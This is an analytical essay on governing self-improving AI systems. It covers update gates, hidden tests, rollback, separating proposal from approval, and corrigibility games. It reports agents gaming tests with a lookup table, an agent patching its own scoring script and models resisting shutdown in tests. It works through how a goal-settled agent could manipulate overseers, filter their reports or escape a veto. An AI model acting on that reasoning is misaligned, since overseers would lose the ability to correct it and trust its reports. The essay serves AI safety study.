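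A gate can also approve bad updates by chance, even with a correct answer key. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while a second model proposed edits to their instructions. The gate scored every edit on the same 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 measured whether accuracy had really improved. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a useless edit will often raise the score.

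In one version of the experiment, the proposer could make one edit that was certain to help a lot. The gate also accepted other edits. Of all the edits it accepted, 30% to 42% brought no gain on the separate questions, and 10% to 33% made the model worse. In another version, no large gain was available, but the gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. The most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

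ZayxShawn's alternative gate compares the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old version is right. It accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When the large gain was available, this gate accepted only the helpful edit.

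The stricter gate sometimes missed part of a real gain. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 percentage points, the simple rule captured all of it, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. The stricter gate accepted no harmful edits but gained only 14 points, which illustrates the trade-off between soundness and completeness. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tries 100 useless edits could approve about five of them. Since the largest model had only 3 billion parameters and the edits changed only its instructions, the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems.

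An average score can conceal the loss of a particular skill. *SAGE* (2026) found that, with every model tested, the standard gate let through updates that raised the average while breaking things the agent had previously done well. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses by freezing agents at successive points while they learned simulated trading tasks. One method, SkillOpt, finished 0.76 above a non-learning agent on new tasks similar to those it had practised. But it scored 0.27 below that agent when conditions changed, and it lost more of what it had learned earlier. Lin and colleagues also found that agents often produced updates with substantial real gains but selected updates that fell short of the best available, which means the selection step was incomplete in the terms used by Moser and colleagues.

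Hidden tests make false approvals less likely. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and withheld a second set. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, which combined the same features the way a real user would. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table for the test inputs. These agents were writing software for others, but a system writing its own software could take the same shortcut.

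Several of the same researchers then used hidden scores as the gate that decides which self-improvements to accept. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a research agent proposed 99 rewrites of its own code over eight days. The versions under test saw only public scores, while the gate used results on data they never saw. It accepted seven rewrites, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Quality improved along with the score. The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks, and on a separate family of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent gamed its visible score fell from 55% to 32%, although the gate had never measured this.

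This success warrants caution. The researchers work for Weco AI, which develops such agents, and one of their two further runs accepted only two rewrites. They also warn that a single false approval caused by noise can derail the rest of the search, since later rewrites build on it. The final agent also included a patch for one of the hidden scoring scripts, which had been crashing on all its test cases whenever one failed. The patch fixed a real bug, but it means that part of the gate was inside the write perimeter.

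### From the theorems to a governor

Moser and colleagues exclude human oversight from their theorems because a gate that consults a person is not a program that always computes its answer. They present this as a reason to base decisions on something outside the loop. But the exemption isn't evidence that people judge updates well, since it applies however poor the person's judgment is. Experiments are needed to find out how often human reviewers are right.

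A human reviewer would also miss some of the failures described above. Someone who approves updates based on timed scores will accept all five updates in the ten-task example. A candidate that can tell a test from real use can behave well during the review and badly afterwards, whether the reviewer is a person or a program.

In their conclusion, Moser and colleagues list occasional "external or human grounding" among the conditions that make guarantees attainable. Their proof does not support including human grounding, because it uses only time limits and a fixed number of proposals. In the experiments, too, the help came from evidence that the system could not alter, such as an answer key, a frozen copy or a hidden test. People had set these up in advance, and a program could apply them. This supports keeping the gate's evidence outside the write perimeter, which a developer can do without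 having a person approve each update.

The theorems support a standing power to reverse updates more strongly than they support human approval of each one. An automatic gate can avoid false approvals if the developer accepts that it will miss some improvements. If the developer is unwilling to miss them, some approvals may be wrong, and a longer test may reveal the mistake only several updates later. By then, rejecting the next proposal will not fix the tasks that earlier updates broke, so someone, or some mechanism outside the system, must be able to restore an earlier version.

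## Stopping a change and undoing it

An AI agent might check a user's permission before every protected action. To save money, an update makes the agent remember the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. Later, the service begins to let one person delegate permission to another. If the first person withdraws that permission, the second person's token stays the same, so the updated agent keeps acting without permission. The update was safe when the agent adopted it but became unsafe when the service changed, so a check at adoption could not have been enough. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments built around updates like this one.

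### Where a governor can act

Before an update takes effect, the governor needs to know what would change and how the new version performs on tests that its proposer cannot alter. It must also be able to stop that version from running. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of improvement into generating candidate updates, selecting one and committing it to the system. A reviewer who ranks the candidates influences the selection, but is not a governor unless the update can be committed only with the reviewer's consent. Even a governor able to block updates would have had little reason to refuse the permission update, which passed every test then in force and did the same work at lower cost.

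In a staged release, a small share of users get the update first. The governor then needs a comparison of the old and new versions on similar requests, and the power to stop the spread and return those users to the old version. Small stages miss rare faults. If a fault appears independently in one request in 10,000, the chance that it shows up at all in a stage of 10,000 requests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

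and the stage needs about 30,000 requests to bring the chance to 95%. No stage would have exposed the permission fault if delegation arrived after the release was complete.

Once harm appears, the governor needs a record of which version acted, what it did and which rules applied, kept by something other than the agent. The governor must also be able to replace the faulty version with a safe one, which requires someone to have saved an older version and whatever it needs to run. If no saved version is safe under the new rules, the governor can only halt the agent, which also stops all the work that users are entitled to.

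### Keeping the power out of the system's reach

None of these powers is reliable if the system can edit the mechanism behind it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) give this point a formal basis by modeling a program that holds a complete description of its own code. In each round, the program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program, which runs in the next round. It can change any part of its code, including the part that makes the edits. They argue that such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of edits, and that it remains a working self-improver until the last edit.

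Corollary A1 applies this to safeguards. If the code contains a rule against some action, some series of edits rewrites that rule, since edits can reach every part of the code. An evaluator that rejects such edits cannot guarantee the rule, because it belongs to the same code and can also be rewritten. The rule can hold unconditionally only if it is enforced by something outside the program that the program cannot write to, that is, something outside the write perimeter.

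The corollary shows that a safeguard can change, so a developer cannot count on it surviving merely because it is in the code. But the corollary gives no probability that a real system will remove the safeguard. Its proof uses a procedure for generating edits chosen for the purpose, along with an evaluator that accepts every edit. A particular program has one fixed procedure, and its edits may never touch the safeguard. The simplest example is a program that always outputs an unchanged copy of itself.

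Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also say that nobody has shown that current language models meet the formal framework's conditions. A language model would need an adequate description of its own parameters and the ability to change them deliberately. They find no established evidence that deployed models have either, and the parameters are far too numerous to fit in the text a model can process at once. The code around a model, however, consists of ordinary symbols, so the framework applies to it directly. Even without the theorem, it is clear that an agent with permission to edit its own files can already change a safeguard stored in them.

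"Must Advanced AI Have a Governor?" then moves from requiring an outside boundary to requiring a human one. It calls human and institutional oversight "presently the only" natural boundary of this kind, and concludes that a human in the loop is a structural necessity for any system that comes close to meeting the paper's conditions. The corollary doesn't support this step, because it allows the boundary to be a separate runtime (the software that executes the program), a piece of hardware or an institution. A separate machine that holds the release key and applies a fixed check would qualify, provided the system could not write to it.

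A human veto also fails the corollary's test if it passes through software that the system can edit, or if the reviewer sees only a summary that the system wrote, because part of the veto then lies inside the write perimeter. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang guard against the first problem by asking developers to keep the veto's infrastructure physically and administratively separate.

A better argument for giving people a role is that someone has to update the rules the boundary enforces when a service introduces delegated permission. If the system could do this itself, it would again be able to change the boundary. People therefore need authority over the boundary, but they don't need to approve each edit that passes through it.

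### Detecting a failure does not end it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied what happens between discovering a failure and recovering from it. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that handled login sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent. In each round, the model proposed two revisions, and tests determined which of the revisions and the current program, if any, qualified to run. Separate hidden tests recorded unauthorised actions and whether the program completed the work it was allowed to do, so a program that refused everything could not count as a success.

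In one experiment, three editing models produced 72 series of programs under full testing. After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new permission rule of the kind described above. The new rule made 22 of the 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original programs, which still checked permission every time.

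The researchers then varied which tests a program had to pass before an editor could revise it and which it had to pass before it could run. "Old" means that a result from before the rule change still counted.

| Tests for what to edit | Tests for what to run | Unsafe programs after ten rounds, out of 72 | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 32 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 32 |
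| Old | Current | 0 | 72 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 72 |

Updating the tests for what to run stopped all the unsafe programs from running, at least on the original tests, while updating the tests for what to edit stopped none. On new combinations of events, two programs were still unsafe when only the tests for what to run were up to date, and none were unsafe when both sets were up to date.

A system may also fail to use a safe replacement that it has stored. In 48 further series, the researchers used parts of existing self-improvement software, which keeps an archive of past programs and their scores. When the software chose programs by their old scores, it kept the same 22 unsafe programs through 100 rounds of editing, although each archive held a correct alternative. In a matched comparison of 60 rounds, refreshing the scores reduced the number of unsafe programs from 22 to 0 on the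 original tests and from 25 to 3 on new combinations of events.

Rejecting bad updates can also leave a failure in place. If the current program and both proposed revisions fail their tests, an update gate that correctly rejects the revisions leaves the failing program running. "Must Advanced AI Have a Governor?" reports an experiment in which two editing models each received the same 42 failing programs, and this situation arose 14 times. Keeping the current program left it unsafe in all 14 cases, while restoring the original program made it safe in all 14. The proposals and test results were identical under both rules, so the difference came entirely from the decision about what to run after a rejection. A governor that could block updates but not halt or reverse them would have left the unsafe program running in these cases.

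The older version was also useful for repair. For each of 42 failed programs, the researchers had the same editing model revise the failed code in one attempt and the original program in another, with the same tests and feedback. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the model had started from the failed code, compared with one when it had started from the original. Devstral 2 repaired all its programs either way, but Qwen3 Coder did much better when it started from the original.

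In a study of 288 matched comparisons over 12 rounds, two policies preserved both safety and the improvements. One tested every version in full, and the other rolled back to a saved version that passed the current tests. Both ended with fully correct programs and cut the cost of running the service by an average of more than 43% compared with the original programs. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only briefly.

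The programs were small and started out correct, people had written down the rules, and the researchers assumed the tests were right. Automatic rules decided what to run, so the results support a standing power to halt and roll back but don't show that a person must exercise it. When another rule change made every saved program invalid, rolling back could not help, and the only protection was to pause until an editor produced a program that passed.

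### What a rollback leaves behind

In those experiments, restoring the old program restored the old behaviour. An agent with a lasting memory is harder to restore. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a ratchet in which the longer a bad change stays in place, the more it affects other parts of the agent, and the less it helps to reverse only that change.

Tallam tested this on an agent that read a written description of its own character before every task. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited description, the agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it stored memories of those exchanges. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent answered five risky questions, such as whether to install a security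 patch on incomplete information, and a second model scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style.

| Description | Memories from the edited period | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived the rollback was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

An inspector who read only the description would have found it fully restored, while about two-thirds of the unwanted shift remained.

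This test used five questions, one family of models and a model as judge, so it demonstrates the effect but does not establish how large it usually is. Tallam followed it with a pilot on models from two providers, using ten tasks and comparing the text of the answers directly. Measured by meaning, the corresponding ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the "memory" in the pilot was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers that the agents had not written. Adding almost any text to a model's input can change its answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate this effect from a residue of the bad instruction.

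Both experiments involved only reversible changes. Restoring the description and deleting the memories would have given the model the same input as at the start. The rollback failed because it reversed only one of the two changes. To restore an agent's behaviour, a governor needs a saved copy of the agent's instructions, memory, tools and parameters, all from the same moment.

A complete rollback also erases everything useful that the agent has learned since the saved copy was made. Removing only the harmful part requires a record of what came from it. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that stores an unsafe shortcut as a reusable skill, after which a developer trains another model on the agent's work. Deleting the skill does not change the second model. The governor would have to trace the shortcut to that model and be able to withdraw the model too. Restoring a saved copy also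 cannot reverse what an agent has done outside its own software, such as sending a payment or disclosing a file.

### Separating proposals from approval

Since rollback is difficult and often incomplete, it matters who can make a change to begin with. One design lets the system propose changes but not approve them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a runtime for agents in which the part that proposes improvements could at first change only policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a list of blocked actions. The proposal format cannot express a change to the tests used to judge proposals. The system must also predict the effect of each proposal, and the runtime discards the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

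A later version of the runtime also lets the system improve its abilities. The gate accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain, and can reverse any accepted change in one step. In one run, a small model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate.

Soni concedes that these results come from the project's own tests. The formal checks covered simplified models with at most 291 possible states and left out the learned component that scores risk. The separation is also only between functions within a single runtime, so the same operator may control both sides. This separation keeps the system from approving its own changes but does not stop a company from weakening the gate, which was Sawaf's concern.

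### Letting a system tighten its own limits

Soni's runtime lets the system tighten its own policy without human approval once the change has passed the tests, but only a person can approve a loosening. The software works out whether each change tightens or loosens the policy and does not rely on the proposer's description.

In the published example, the runtime gave each action a risk score and notified someone when the score reached 0.80. After some near misses, the system proposed lowering this threshold to 0.59, so that actions scoring between the two values would also trigger a notification. The proposal passed its tests and took effect automatically. Raising the threshold back to 0.80 would require a person.

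This arrangement reserves human attention for the changes that are more likely to let harm through. But mistaken restrictions accumulate, since each one stays until a person removes it. A system could end up blocking most of its permitted work without breaking the rule. Caution can also cause harm, for instance if a monitoring system blocks a genuine alarm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. A guard that checked each action as it happened prevented unauthorised actions, but some of the edited programs it checked still failed to do permitted work.

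The rule also works only when one policy is clearly stricter than another. A new policy is at least as strict as the old one if every action it allows without intervention was already allowed without intervention under the old one. Lowering a notification threshold meets this condition. Retraining a model usually doesn't, because the new model will do some things that the old one refused, while becoming stricter about others. The rule also wouldn't have caught the permission update, which allowed the same actions as before under the rules in force when the agent adopted it.

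### Reviewing many rounds at once

Another option is to let the system improve and have people review the results at intervals. Reviewers then have to choose which earlier version to compare the current one with. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, not from those of the previous version. Suppose each update shifts behaviour by 0.05 in the same direction and the alarm sounds at 0.44, the limit used in the paper. Comparing with the starting model would trigger the alarm at the ninth update, but comparing with the previous version would never trigger it.

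Their software let a language model revise its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. It was set to stop when quality levelled off, when the drift measure or the estimated risk of losing earlier gains passed its limit, or when an answer met none of the safety constraints. The last condition is weak, because an answer that breaks some constraints but meets others doesn't trigger it. On the truthfulness tasks, the software recorded 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

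Sahoo and colleagues say the warnings came early enough for people to step in, after an average of 4.5 rounds in the tasks that never settled, but they did not test whether people would. Their figures are also a poor basis for a developer's review schedule because they conflict. The paper reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled within the limit and in another that 91.5% did.

Tallam proposes that the pace of review should follow the deepest part of the agent that is changing, not the part that is easiest to read. The argument uses a score for how hard each part is to govern:

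g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. Tallam chose illustrative values and did not measure them. With these values, the written self-description scores only 0.02, although it changes most often, because anyone can read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and the model's parameters score 0.90. This ordering fits the experiment, in which the readable part was the easy one to restore.

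The interval between reviews also limits what a rollback can save. If people review every 20 rounds and the automatic checks miss a bad update in the first round, that update can stay in use for all 20, and the other 19 may build on it. Reversing it could then mean losing the benefits of those later updates too. A reviewer needs the record of the whole interval, not just the latest version. In one group of programs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues followed from a correct start, every series edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a correct program, although unsafe versions had run along the way.

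## Whether the system has reason to accept an override

Halting and rollback work only if the system does not interfere with them. A developer can put the off switch outside the write perimeter, but a capable system might still copy itself to another machine or mislead the people who control the switch. Whether it has reason to do so depends on its goal. Here, a system has reason to accept an override if accepting it raises the expected value of whatever the system is maximising, whether or not it has feelings about being off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down.

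### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is unsure what the action is worth to her.

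Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A human who always judges correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because her decision carries information about the action. A lightning strike that disabled the robot half the time would carry no information, so waiting to see whether it struck would only cut the expected value from 2 to 1.

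Real people make mistakes. If the human wrongly stops good actions and wrongly allows bad ones, both at rate e, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The limit depends on how sure the robot is. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring pays only while e is below 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
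|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. An improving system becomes more confident as it learns what people want, so the people overseeing it must be more reliable for deferring to remain worthwhile.

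Using the same error rate for every decision may undervalue deferring, since people may err less when more is at stake. In the paper's model, the human allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time. Most of her mistakes then lose little utility, so deferring is worth more than her average error rate suggests. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers err.

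Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a very unsure robot can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

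The game also starts with a robot that is already trying to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. Uncertainty also does not guarantee deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves only that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is imperfect.

### What obedience costs

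Accepting a veto is different from following every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and can follow it or do something else. It uses the orders to estimate what the human values. Whenever it obeys, it does exactly as well as a robot that always obeys, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

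"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is best only if the human never gives a mistaken order. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains from using its own judgement, although it takes longer to learn her preferences from her orders.

A correct model is a demanding requirement. Suppose a delivery robot knows that its owner cares about speed and cost but has no concept of noise. She orders it to take a slow, expensive route at night so as not to wake the neighbours. Nothing in the robot's model justifies the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and takes the main street. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose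 models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for each one. If the model couldn't account for too many of them, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was incomplete, and equally well when its model was complete. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

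Their result counts against obeying every order, but a system that disobeys some orders can still have a working off switch. A car can ignore a mistaken instruction to turn left and still stop when the driver brakes. People will sometimes use the switch wrongly, and the off-switch game measures how much is lost when they do.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant obtains code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

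| | Legacy code, for 1.0 | Modern code, for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the human has to decide without knowing which code it found. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she approves. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. So even with a rational human and a shared goal, under the best policy the assistant runs the code without asking her half the time.

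The problem arises because the assistant can't report what it found. If it could name the type of code, she would approve only the matching pairs, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and it could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to a rational human. But they also construct cases in which a partial remedy, either giving the human more information or opening a limited channel between the two, leads the AI to defer less.

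In the game, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move, because nothing is left to stop after the single action. In practice, an assistant might delete files without approval while its user can still halt it, which reduces routine review but keeps the override. The file example is therefore a better argument against requiring approval for every action than against having a switch. This difference disappears when an action is irreversible, since halting the assistant afterwards won't bring back the files.

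Private information can also stop an AI from raising an alarm. In an example from Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a failing bracket, which makes the plan worth −840 on average. On a sound rack it would be worth +430. The operator knows only that 30% of racks are hazardous, so she values the plan at

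0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would approve it. Asking her costs 100. A robot that expects approval anyway does not ask, and the stack is likely to fall. If both sides understood a request as a warning, she would stop the robot. Tong calculates that this understanding would be worth 96 on average compared with never asking.

The operator in this game can intervene only when the robot asks, so she has no standing power to override it. But a stop button alone would not have helped her, because she had no reason to press it. She also needed the sensor readings or a rule requiring the robot to report hazards.

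### An agent that treats its goal as settled

In all these games, the AI can gain from an override because the human may know better. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that expects no such gain. Clark calls an agent's goal settled if the agent treats overrides neither as evidence about what the goal should be nor as a way of catching its own mistakes. The paper is a preprint that he revised through 45 rounds of criticism by AI models, which is not a substitute for peer review.

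A veto lowers the value such an agent expects to achieve, even if nobody has used it yet. The reduction is d = v × L, where v is the probability that people will use the veto and L is the loss the agent expects if they do. For example, if fully achieving the goal is worth 100, and there is a 10% chance of a veto that would lose 50 of that, then d is 5. The goal could be curing a disease or making paper clips, as long as it takes time and an override would set it back. Clark concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition under these conditions. His account of what the agent might do in response is more informative.

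It could simply accept it. It could also make itself so useful that nobody wants to stop it, influence the people who hold the veto, take their power away, or move its operations beyond their reach. Leaving aside any support the agent loses by weakening the people it depends on, the net gain from one of these responses is

R = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the response works, Δ is how much of the loss from the veto it removes, c is the loss from trying, p is the chance that it provokes an intervention, and d′ is the extra loss if it does. Suppose a veto loses the agent 5 points, and an influence campaign has an even chance of removing 4 of them. Running the campaign loses 0.5, and provoking people to intervene would raise the agent's loss from 5 to 50, so d′ is 45. With a 10% chance of provoking them, the net gain is 2 − 0.5 − 4.5 = −3, and the agent does better to accept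 the veto. With a 2% chance, it is 2 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, and the agent gains by running the campaign. The argument therefore shows that the agent has an incentive to respond but not that it will, and better detection can turn the expected gain into a net loss.

A benign goal does not remove an agent's incentive to avoid being overridden. An agent whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by killing people, but it may expect to achieve more if nobody interrupts it. It could filter the reports that overseers receive so that they never see a reason to use the override switch, even though the switch still works and they still control it.

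Overseers also rarely intervene when a system has earned their trust. Clark separates the two cases by asking whether the overseers have an accurate view of the system and could still stop it. Counting overrides isn't enough to distinguish them, since a year without one is consistent with both, so the overseers need information that the system does not control.

### Few overseers, many people affected

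One might expect a goal of human welfare to rule out manipulating overseers, since manipulation harms them. Clark replies that the harm counts for little if the goal adds up everyone's welfare and the overseers are few. Let ρ be the number of people who hold the veto divided by the number whose welfare the goal includes. Let μ be the share of an overseer's welfare that manipulation destroys, and N the share of the goal that the agent gains from manipulation after its other costs. The goal itself deters manipulation only if

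N ≤ μ × ρ

Clark assumes that about 20,000 people at leading AI companies and regulators hold the veto and that the goal covers 8.1 billion people, which makes ρ about 0.0000025. Even if manipulation destroyed an overseer's whole welfare (μ = 1), a campaign that gained 0.1% of the goal would gain about 400 times what it lost. In a community of 10,000 people with 200 of its own members as overseers, ρ would be 2%, and the same campaign would lose more than it gained.

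This result depends on several assumptions besides a settled goal. The goal must add up individual welfare, and the most it can achieve must be about as large as the total welfare of everyone it covers. The manipulation must also affect only the overseers. Their small number no longer matters if the goal counts people's inability to correct the system as a loss to everyone. The result also does not apply to a goal that forbids manipulation outright. The 20,000 figure is an assumption. The calculation shows that a benevolent goal can be written in a way that leaves the veto unprotected, but it is not evidence that any deployed system has such a goal.

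### Why uncertainty reverses the incentive

If the human in the off-switch game errs at rate e, an agent certain that the action is worth +10 loses 10e by deferring to her. An agent that is 60% sure gains 4 − 10e by deferring. When she errs 10% of the time, the first agent loses 1 and the second gains 3, although the human and the switch are the same in both cases.

An agent can also be sure of its goal but unsure of its competence. A bookkeeping system may be certain that it should produce accurate accounts and still benefit from an auditor, because it enters one figure in a thousand wrongly. Clark accepts that this benefit can outweigh the gain from manipulating overseers, no matter how few there are.

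For an improving system, I would expect doubt about competence to be the stronger reason to accept a governor.

No automatic gate can approve every improvement and reject everything else, so a system that understands its own updates accurately should expect some mistakes. Having someone else roll back a bad update would protect the system's goal. But a bad update may also damage that understanding and leave the system confident in its new, worse judgement. The benefit of outside rollback also shrinks as the system becomes more competent and the overseers catch fewer errors.

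An agent's uncertainty about what people want is a weaker safeguard when they try to change its goal than when they try to stop an action. An agent that is trying to find out what people want can learn something from being shut down. But it may have reason to resist being retrained to pursue something else, because the retrained agent would no longer be trying to find out what they want.

Clark conjectures that models have settled goals by default, because current training methods do not make them uncertain about their own objectives, but he concedes that the evidence so far leans the other way. He also gave eight recent models the premises of his argument and asked what followed. Six concluded in most attempts that the agent has reason to make an override less likely or less damaging. The answers, which were scored by a single AI model, show that models can work out the argument, not that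 they act on it. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests designed to provoke it, which shows that the behaviour can occur but not how common it is.

### Corrigibility without uncertainty

Other proposals try to make an agent accept shutdown even when it has no doubts about its goal. An early one, by Soares and colleagues in 2015, adjusts the agent's goal so that it is indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. But the agent then has no reason to keep the switch working. As Clark recounts, Soares and colleagues proved that their agent would not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that its successors accept shutdown too, which is a serious weakness if the system helps to build its own replacement.

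The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent would complete 10 tasks if people shut it down after a day and 70 if they let it run for a week. It prefers 11 tasks to 10 in a one-day run, and 71 to 70 in a one-week run, but has no preference between a one-day run and a one-week run. One extra task in the longer run would make an indifferent agent prefer that run, but it doesn't give an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to prefer either.

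Now suppose the agent could make shutdown less likely by using effort that could have completed one task. It would then complete 9 tasks in a day or 69 in a week, so it would do worse however long the run lasted. It would gain only a better chance of a longer run, which it does not prefer. Thornley's agent is also neutral about run length, meaning that it won't give up tasks to shift the odds from one length to another, so it doesn't interfere with the switch.

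Clark acknowledges that such an agent falls outside his argument, which assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A developer would still have to train these preferences into a system and preserve them as it changed. They also cover only part of what a governor does. A governor can block an update without changing how long the system runs, so the system could still prefer a one-week run with the update to a one-week run without it.

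*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes another approach, by Nayebi, which ranks the agent's objectives in strict order. If accepting shutdown ranks above the task, no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for converting any goal into one that leads the system to accept updates. If these methods work in practice, a system would accept correction even if its developer had got the goal wrong.

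### When the wrong person holds the switch

A system that accepts every correction will accept corrections from whoever controls it, including a thief with stolen credentials or a general who has just seized power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need fewer of them. One proposed remedy is conditional corrigibility, under which a system accepts a correction only if its designers, properly informed, would have wanted it to.

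This condition lets the system decide which overrides count. A system with damaged judgement could mistake a lawful shutdown for a coup, the kind of failure an outside governor is meant to correct. An agent with a settled goal would also benefit from concluding that the shutdown was a coup.

Some defenders of conditional corrigibility go further and argue that an AI able to recognise a tyrant is good enough to govern, which would make human overseers unnecessary. But recognising that an order to fire on a crowd is wrong takes far less judgement than running a country. As Rost argues, even excellent judgement would not give the AI a right to rule. And if its values turned out to be wrong, nobody would be left with the power to correct them.

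A better answer is to separate the powers that "override" combines. A tyrant mostly needs a system to do things, and a halt only stops it. A system can therefore accept every halt while refusing some orders. Halts can still do harm, for example if a ruler switches off a system that monitors an election. Retraining is more dangerous, because whoever controls it can train the system to stop refusing. Rollback has some of the same risk, since whoever controls it could restore a version that predates a safeguard.

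A developer could let any one of five keyholders halt the system but require three of them to approve retraining or a rollback. A thief with one key could then stop the system but not redirect it. This arrangement would lead to more mistaken halts, just as extra checkers block more sound updates. Requiring three approvals also slows the repair of a bad update, although any keyholder can halt the system in the meantime. The arrangement protects against a tyrant only if the five are independent of one another, because a ruler who can dismiss them all in effect controls every key.

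## Whether the governor can tell when to intervene

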